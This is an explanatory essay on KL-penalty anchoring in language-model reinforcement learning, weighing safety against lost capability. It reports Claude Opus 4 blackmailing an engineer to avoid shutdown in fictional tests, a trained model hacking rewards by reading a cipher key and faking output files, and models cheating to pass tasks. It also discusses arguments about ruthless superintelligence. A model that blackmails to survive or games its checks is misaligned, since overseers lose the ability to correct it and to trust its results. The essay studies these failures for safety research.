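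A small experiment suggests that training affects more than what the model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a pleasant task and a harmful one. The model completed the user's message with the result that led to the pleasant task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Over 50 variations, the pretrained version usually gave the two results about equal odds. This could mean that the network has preferences of its own, or just that the Assistant's traits carry over into other text. The researchers do not think their observations settle the question.

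The main objection to relying on characters is that reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behavior without them. Networks that learned chess and Go entirely from self-play had no human characters to draw on. The more developers train language models for reward, the more likely such behavior is to emerge in them too, and Marks and colleagues agree that this is likely to weaken one of their reasons for trusting the theory. Their other reason is that adapting an existing character is usually the easiest way for a network to do well in training. That may stop being true for tasks unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories directly.

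They report that the theory did not seem to become less useful during 2025, even though developers greatly increased this kind of training. But they call this an intuitive impression, so it is weak evidence about systems that receive much more of this training.

### When the anchor is the source of the harm

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional situations where an AI could achieve its goal by doing something seriously wrong. In the best-known test, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96% of the time.

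Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in a longer report also titled *Teaching Claude Why*. Alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that later training had accidentally rewarded such behavior. They now think the main cause was a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the tests had the model acting on its own with software tools. In this unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. It apparently treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In one of the tests, it behaved worse when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

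If the blackmail came from staying too close to the pretrained model, a stronger penalty for departing from that model would probably have preserved the behavior instead of preventing it. People also commit blackmail, so a measure of how humanlike the response was would not have identified it as a problem.

The tests were fictional scenarios designed to elicit this behavior, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a model would do it in ordinary use. But the tests do show that behavior close to human-written text can be harmful even when no reward moves the model away from that text.

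### Imitation and reward-seeking

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that the motives of an AI system, including an artificial superintelligence (ASI), depend on where its abilities come from. He observes that random actions almost never start a company or produce a new science, so any system that does such things must have some way of finding the right actions. He thinks only two ways work in practice.

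One is imitation, in which the system predicts what a skilled person would do and does that. Most people are not ruthless, so a system that imitates them isn't either. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that bring it about. This search considers any means that works, so given the aim of making a person happy, it might find that drugging them is the surest method. Similarly, a system given a rule against lying can end up only avoiding getting caught.

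Byrnes thinks today's language models are mostly well behaved because they rely on imitation. He makes the case at greater length in *Foom & Doom 2*, where he contrasts these models with brains, whose competence he attributes to reinforcement learning. But he expects superintelligence to require consequentialism. He thinks developers will either modify language models to rely on it or replace them with a different kind of system that does.

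To explain why, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position would invent new sciences, as they have done without outside help since the Stone Age. For the models to do the same, some process would have to select which new ideas to keep. He argues that errors would pile up unless this selection depended on what works, and that the models' original human training would matter less and less over the centuries.

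A commenter on the essay replies that people are consequentialists too, yet they invented all those things without becoming ruthless because they also have social instincts. If a system could imitate the whole process by which people learn and invent, including the instincts that restrain them, it might go far beyond its data and still have humanlike aims. Byrnes answers that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between well enough to learn an entirely new subject the same way. The commenter suspects that developers could get past this limit, but would probably make the system ruthless by accident unless they were careful or lucky.

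The essay does not discuss KL penalties, but an anchored planner combines both of Byrnes's sources of ability, and λ sets the balance between them. At a low λ, the planner's behavior comes mostly from the search for reward, and the imitation policy mainly affects how it pursues that reward. In the car sales example, an agent with λ at 0.05 still talks like a salesperson, but its honesty depends mostly on how much reward honesty brings. If Byrnes is right about motives, the humanlike manner that remains at a low λ is not evidence of humanlike restraint. This point would hold even if his forecast about what imitation can achieve were wrong.

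Developers can look for a model's motives in the reasoning it writes before it acts, but an anchor may make that reasoning less informative. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported in June 2026 that a KL penalty did not stop language models from learning to hack their reward and made their written reasoning less faithful to what they did.

### Training a better anchor

Developers can improve on the anchor that human text gives them by first training the model toward better behavior, then using the result as the starting point and anchor for reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues show that this can help a great deal, and that some kinds of training help much more than others.

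They began with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of cases on average across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then trained it on different sets of examples:

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior afterward |
|---|---|---|
| The AI resists a temptation like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | 30 million | 3% |
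| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of correct behavior made surprisingly little difference until the reasons for the behavior were added. The advice examples worked as well as a set 28 times larger, even though the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act, and without this step the misbehavior rate was 19%.

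In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues changed the pretrained model more directly by training it on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably, written in the style of ordinary pretraining text. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is encouraging for anchoring because it suggests that reward training need not erase a good starting character.

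According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is less impressive because it had trained on situations resembling the tests. The slightly earlier Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on such situations. It almost never blackmailed, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on a test can hide a problem without fixing it, which is partly why they preferred the advice examples.

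Even the better methods rely on good character carrying over to new situations, because developers cannot write examples for every one. A model may also learn to recite its constitution without acting on it. The calculations for long sequences of actions require disasters to be rarer than one in a million, and a score of zero on a few tests cannot establish that. The exponential factor will also strengthen any harmful behavior left in an improved anchor, however slight, if that behavior earns a high enough reward.

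The character trained this way is supposed to be more honest than most people and, as Marks and colleagues suggest, comfortable with humans modifying it or switching it off, which few people would be. The argument that such an anchor is safe therefore depends on how well its developers designed and tested it, rather than on how closely it resembles people.

### More power than any person has had

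No record of human behavior covers a person who could run thousands of copies of themselves or outthink every institution that might stop them. Most people in the data depended on others. Employees could lose their jobs, and even dictators needed soldiers willing to obey. Some of the good behavior in the data comes from conscience and some from these constraints. A model that imitates people can predict this behavior well without separating the two causes, and the difference would matter only once the constraints were gone.

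The closest evidence comes from history, and it is mixed. Some rulers with almost unlimited power killed millions of people, while others governed fairly well or gave up their power. An anchor that accurately modeled how people behave with that much power would assign substantial probability to abuses, and a planner anchored to it would choose them if they earned more reward.

A pure imitator might never gain power. Cohen and Hutter answer arguments that advanced imitators would be dangerous, and they find that most of these arguments involve a subroutine within the imitator, which resembles the worry about agency outside the Assistant. But their reassurance applies to imitators without an added search for reward. A planner that gains power also moves into situations its anchor has never seen, where a learned anchor may constrain it least.

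Stories rarely feature characters who coordinate well with many copies of themselves or are content to have no lasting memory, so Marks and colleagues propose that developers write such characters into the training data. This might work, but it would be hard to check. Developers can put a model in a simulated position of great power, but if it treats the scene as fiction, as Claude 4 apparently did in the blackmail tests, it may behave differently than it would with real power.

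## How much superhuman ability a strong anchor gives up

A penalty for departing from human behavior also applies to good solutions that people would not find. Silver and Sutton expect the best plans to look quite unlike human ones. If they are right, a strong anchor would give up much of a planner's superhuman ability. For many kinds of reward, we can calculate the most a planner could gain under a given limit on KL divergence from human behavior.

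### What a KL budget can buy

Suppose the anchor's rewards are sub-Gaussian with spread σ, which means roughly that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A planner's expected gain over the anchor is then at most

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

The proof uses the solution to the anchored objective:

- For a penalty weight λ, the best policy scores λ · ln Z, where Z is the anchor's average of exp(u/λ). No planner can score higher.
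- Measure rewards from the anchor's mean. For sub-Gaussian rewards, ln Z is at most σ²/(2λ²), so every planner's gain is at most λ · KL + σ²/(2λ).
- This holds for any λ. Choosing λ = σ/√(2 · KL) makes the limit as tight as possible and gives the formula above.

If the rewards are exactly normal, an anchored planner reaches this limit. The last column of the table assumes that they are.

| KL budget (nats) | Largest average gain | How often the anchor alone does that well |
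|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.4σ | 1 in 3 attempts |
| 1 | 1.4σ | 1 in 13 |
| 10 | 4.5σ | 1 in 260,000 |
| 40 | 8.9σ | 1 in 5 × 10¹⁸ |

Doubling the gain takes four times the budget. With a budget of 10 nats, the planner's average result could match the anchor's best result in a few hundred thousand attempts. On a task where results vary by degree, such as making a program run faster, that would probably be better than nearly anyone's result.

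The budget in the first row keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster below 1%. It leaves almost no room for superhuman ability, because the anchor equals or beats the planner's average result a third of the time.

For an all-or-nothing task, how far a planner must diverge from the anchor depends on how often the anchor succeeds. To always succeed at something the anchor does once in 10²⁰ tries, the planner needs a KL divergence of 46 nats from the anchor.

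### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Move 37 of the second game looked like a mistake to some commentators, but AlphaGo went on to win. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a person would play that move.

Always playing a move as rare as move 37 uses 9.2 nats. If a win is worth 1 and λ is 0.1, the move would have to raise the chance of winning by about 92 percentage points to become as likely as the usual move, which is impossible in an even position. If λ is 0.001, 0.9 points would be enough. A strong penalty would therefore have ruled out move 37, while a limit of 10 nats for the whole game would have allowed one move like it.

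AlphaGo had something like an anchor, since a network trained on human games suggested moves to its search. But in this kind of search, the implicit penalty for departing from those suggestions weakens as the search runs longer, and AlphaGo's search ran long enough for the move's estimated value to outweigh its rarity.

The anchor's penalty on a good idea can also shrink once people adopt the idea. Professional Go players now use many moves they learned from Go programs, so an anchor trained on recent human games would penalize some of those moves much less than one trained on older games.

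### Solving a puzzle in a different way

With a strong anchor, a system can lose even ordinary human ability. Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, describes such a case in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* (jessicata, 2016). Suppose a person and an AI system can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI cannot do it the way a person would. If it learns to imitate a person filling in the grid, the imitation will usually be wrong, because the AI cannot reproduce the reasoning behind each number. That poor imitation becomes the anchor.

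For example, suppose the puzzle has 50 empty squares and the imitator has an even chance of getting each one right, so it completes the whole puzzle about once in 10¹⁵ tries. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that to at most one in 10¹³, so in practice it never solves the puzzle. A planner with a KL penalty can solve it almost every time if a solution is worth 1 and λ is well below 0.029. Taylor points out that nothing then ensures that the planner solves the puzzle in a human way.

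The solution takes 35 nats, although any patient person could have found it. How often this happens depends on how well the imitator reproduces human reasoning. Language models trained on written explanations reproduce it much better than a system that sees only completed grids.

### Many small improvements

A planner can sometimes achieve superhuman results using only choices that people often make, without anything like AlphaGo's move 37. Suppose a task consists of 100,000 decisions, each with two options that people choose equally often, one slightly better than the other. A person picks the better option about 50,000 times, with a standard deviation of 158. A planner that picks it 57% of the time diverges from human behavior by only 0.01 nats per decision, but it picks the better option about 57,000 times, which is 44 standard deviations above the human average.

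The calculation is the same as for the slightly biased coin, but the outcome here is good instead of harmful. The total divergence is 1,000 nats. If designers allowed only 10 nats for the whole task, the planner could improve on the average by no more than 4.5 standard deviations, or about 700 decisions. In a long task, a limit on each decision therefore gives up little ability but guarantees little about safety. Limiting the total guarantees much more about safety but gives up much more ability.

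Chess and Go agents have beaten their imitation policies more than 90% of the time while predicting people slightly better, which suggests that small improvements can have large effects. In Diplomacy and Hanabi, some anchored agents scored higher than unanchored ones because playing well partly meant fitting in with other players, though the anchors that helped most in Diplomacy were light.

### Learning Go without people

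AlphaGo Zero (2017), a later version of DeepMind's program, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol in all 100 games they played. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player beat it within a day of training.

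AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many standard human opening sequences before it began playing some of its own more often. Human play was therefore not arbitrary, though better play was possible.

If a strong player chooses among five good moves where a random player chooses among 200 legal ones, each move adds ln(40), or 3.7 nats, of divergence from random play. By this rough estimate, the program moved about 370 nats from its starting policy over 100 moves. Any tight limit on total divergence from that policy would have prevented this, although a program that started out playing like a professional would have needed to diverge much less.

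Go has a perfect simulator and an exact score, so DeepMind could drop the human data and risk only losing games. Developers of language models have made a similar choice for tasks with automatic checks, but their models start from human text and the checks are less reliable than a Go score.

### Reasoning models without the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a method for training a language model to reason at length about math problems. It omits the KL penalty, arguing that the restriction is unnecessary because such a model can move far from its starting point during training. That reason more naturally suggests that the restriction would hinder training.

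The method reached 50% accuracy on AIME, a competition for high school students, compared with 30% for a standard algorithm. The paper measures the effect of five changes, but removing the penalty isn't one of them, so we can't tell from this result how much the penalty would have reduced accuracy.

One of the five changes does show how a limit can hold back unusual choices. The standard algorithm limits how much a single update can raise a token's probability, usually to 1.2 times its previous value. A token at 1% can then rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Loosening the upper limit to 1.28 kept the model's responses more varied and raised accuracy from 36% to 38%. A KL penalty instead penalizes distance from the original model, but it also restricts rare choices the most.

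Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, compared training with and without a KL penalty. They trained small language models on computer terminal tasks that often took more than 20 steps. Training frequently collapsed after about 300 updates. A small penalty made the collapse less severe but led to lower reward overall, so they left it out. Their 9-billion-parameter model still improved from 16% to 29% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of difficult terminal tasks.

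Some of the reward lost to the penalty may not reflect lost ability. A later review by a language model flagged 76% of the original 14,601 training tasks as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution, and another 11% as giving away the answer. On such tasks, a model can earn more reward without doing better work. Ivison and colleagues then repaired most of the tasks but do not report repeating the comparison.

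They also found two clear cases of reward hacking in the trained 9-billion-parameter model. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher but read the secret key from the program's memory instead. It described this as cheating in its reasoning but submitted the answer anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, then created placeholder files and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. Without a similar check of a model trained with the penalty, we cannot tell whether an anchor would have prevented this behavior.

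### Closeness to a more recent policy

Developers who stop anchoring a model to its original version often still keep it close to something else during training. *GLM-5* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer Z.ai on its model, describes training with two copies of the model, one that generates responses and one that learns from them. The two copies can assign different probabilities to the same token, and training ignores tokens for which those probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. This keeps the learning stable but doesn't keep the model close to its original version.

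The same report describes a problem that an anchor might have reduced. GLM-5 went through several stages of reinforcement learning, and each stage could weaken skills learned in earlier ones. As a final step, the developers trained the model to match its earlier versions. The training signal for each token was the logarithm of the ratio of the earlier version's probability to the current model's. Maximizing this signal on average is equivalent to minimizing KL(model‖earlier version). The developers had removed the KL penalty to speed up learning, and the final step used the same quantity as its whole objective to recover the lost skills.

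They also used responses written by human experts, because training on model-written text tended to produce wordy, formulaic answers. These responses give the model human examples of style, which is judged by human readers.

Moonshot AI's recent Kimi recipes have no reference policy either, but *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the training objective for earlier Kimi models implicitly keeps each new policy near a recent one. A recipe without a fixed anchor can therefore still limit how far the policy moves at each step.

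For agents that use tools, Lambert considers drift from the policy that generated the training data a more pressing problem than drift from the original model. Episodes can last several minutes, so the data often come from a copy of the model that is already out of date. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) therefore keeps the familiar formula but uses that recent copy as the anchor.

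*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), which trains models on logical reasoning with formally checked proofs, still follows the older practice of penalizing departures from a fixed reference policy.

Open recipes only partly show how the strongest systems were trained. *DAPO* said in March 2025 that OpenAI's account of o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 concealed key training details. This limits what we can learn from AI systems' 2026 results in mathematics. A proof that mathematicians can follow easily might still have been extremely improbable under the original model. To know how much ability an anchor would have given up, we would need the developers to publish whether they used one and how far training moved the model from its starting point.

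### Resetting the anchor

A compromise is to keep the penalty but replace the anchor from time to time, as Ackermann and colleagues did. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) did this in unusually long training runs. In one run, scores on programming problems suddenly dropped. In other cases, progress stalled and the KL divergence jumped. The researchers then made the current policy the new reference, cleared the optimizer's memory of past updates, and continued training.

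Huang and colleagues explain why a fixed anchor can be a poor choice even when the original model is good. In their example, the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Ordinary reinforcement learning steadily raises the average reward by strengthening responses that are good but not the best, while the best response becomes so rare that it has almost no effect on training. The number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially as developers ask for results closer to the best possible.

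A KL penalty toward the original model does not prevent this collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the model to get close to the highest reward, and a weak penalty pulls the model back only after it has almost stopped giving the best response. Huang and colleagues prove that frequent resets avoid the problem for a simplified kind of model. Each round can have a strong penalty because it only needs to make a small improvement, and the rounds together can still reach the highest reward. Their example is deliberately simple, but they expect the same collapse in real training.

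Resets are a safety problem because they remove the limit on total change. If each round finds the exact solution, it multiplies the current anchor's probabilities by exp(u/λ). After k rounds, the policy is the same as if the original anchor had been used once with a penalty weight of λ/k.

In the two-action example with λ at 1, the rare action has a probability of 0.165% after one round and 13% after ten, and it is almost certain after a hundred. The penalty keeps the planner's change in each round small, but it doesn't limit the total change over many rounds.

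Resets would be safer if developers tested each new policy for harmful behavior before making it the next anchor. In *Scaling Up RL*, stalled progress and falling scores prompted the resets.

### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning may keep a model fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers. They taught a language model with 3 billion parameters to solve math problems, answer science questions and use tools, and taught a larger robot-control model to pick up a can. The reward depended only on success or failure.

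Both methods could learn the new tasks, but supervised fine-tuning damaged the models' other skills, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Forgetting closely tracked the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own responses. It can only strengthen things the model already does sometimes, whereas an outside set of answers may be very unlike anything the model would write. To test this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct answers in the image experiment were closest to the original model's behavior. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so closeness to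 the original behavior seems to protect old skills, whichever training method is used.

They also prove that, under idealized conditions and with a pass-or-fail reward, reinforcement learning ends at the successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If that model can represent every possible policy, the result is the original model with all its failures removed, and successful responses keep the same odds relative to one another.

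That result has mixed implications for safety. Suppose a starting model solves a programming task honestly in 9.9% of attempts and passes by cheating in 0.1%. After training, it cheats 1% of the time. If a harder task cuts its honest solutions to 0.01% of attempts while cheating stays at 0.1%, the trained model cheats 91% of the time. In both cases, no policy that always passes is closer to the original than the trained one. Staying close to the original keeps a model from inventing strange strategies when ordinary ones work, but it favors the easiest way to pass, which on hard tasks may be cheating.

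The tests of forgetting covered general knowledge, common-sense reasoning, following instructions, writing code and questions that invite common misconceptions. They did not cover refusing dangerous requests or behaving honestly when dishonesty would be advantageous. Some safe behavior may survive in the same way as other old skills, particularly if the new task is unrelated to it. But if the new task rewards breaking a promise or skipping a safety check, training on it works directly against safe behavior.

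Shenfeld and colleagues got the best predictions from KL(original‖trained), but KL in this direction barely rises when training adds a new, very rare behavior. A model could therefore keep all its old skills, score well on this measure and still have learned a dangerous behavior that it rarely shows.

It is also unknown whether the pattern holds for the largest models, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. GLM-5 needed a separate stage to recover lost skills, which suggests that this natural closeness is not always enough even to preserve ability.

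### Beyond the base model's reach

If reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does, it might never produce abilities that the pretrained base model lacks. A moderate anchor would then give up little ability, because there would be little to gain from moving far from the base model.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) makes base models begin their answers with a short cue that leads into step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning then added little to the math accuracy of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The trained models differed most from their base models in the opening tokens of a response and much less after that. Training seems mainly to have taught them to start responses in a way that led to reasoning they could already do.

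*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training with verifiable rewards can first narrow and then widen what a model can do. Early training reinforces answers the model was already likely to give, which makes it more reliable but less varied. New kinds of reasoning may require much longer training, but many runs stop after only a few hundred steps, according to other researchers cited in the paper. Studies of short runs may therefore underestimate what training can add.

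AlphaGo Zero shows that a system can get far beyond anything its starting policy would produce. A random player would essentially never play a superhuman game of Go, but it can beat another random player, then learn to beat that winner, and so on, so the next improvement is always within reach.

Language models would need something similar. Suppose a proof depends on four new ideas, and the model finds each one once in a thousand tries if it already has the earlier ones. The base model would find the whole proof once in a trillion tries, so it would learn almost nothing if only the finished proof were rewarded. If a checker can reward each idea separately, a few thousand tries may be enough to learn each one. By the time the model can produce the proof every time, it has moved 27.6 nats from the base model, the same distance it would have to move to make a one-in-a-trillion disaster certain.
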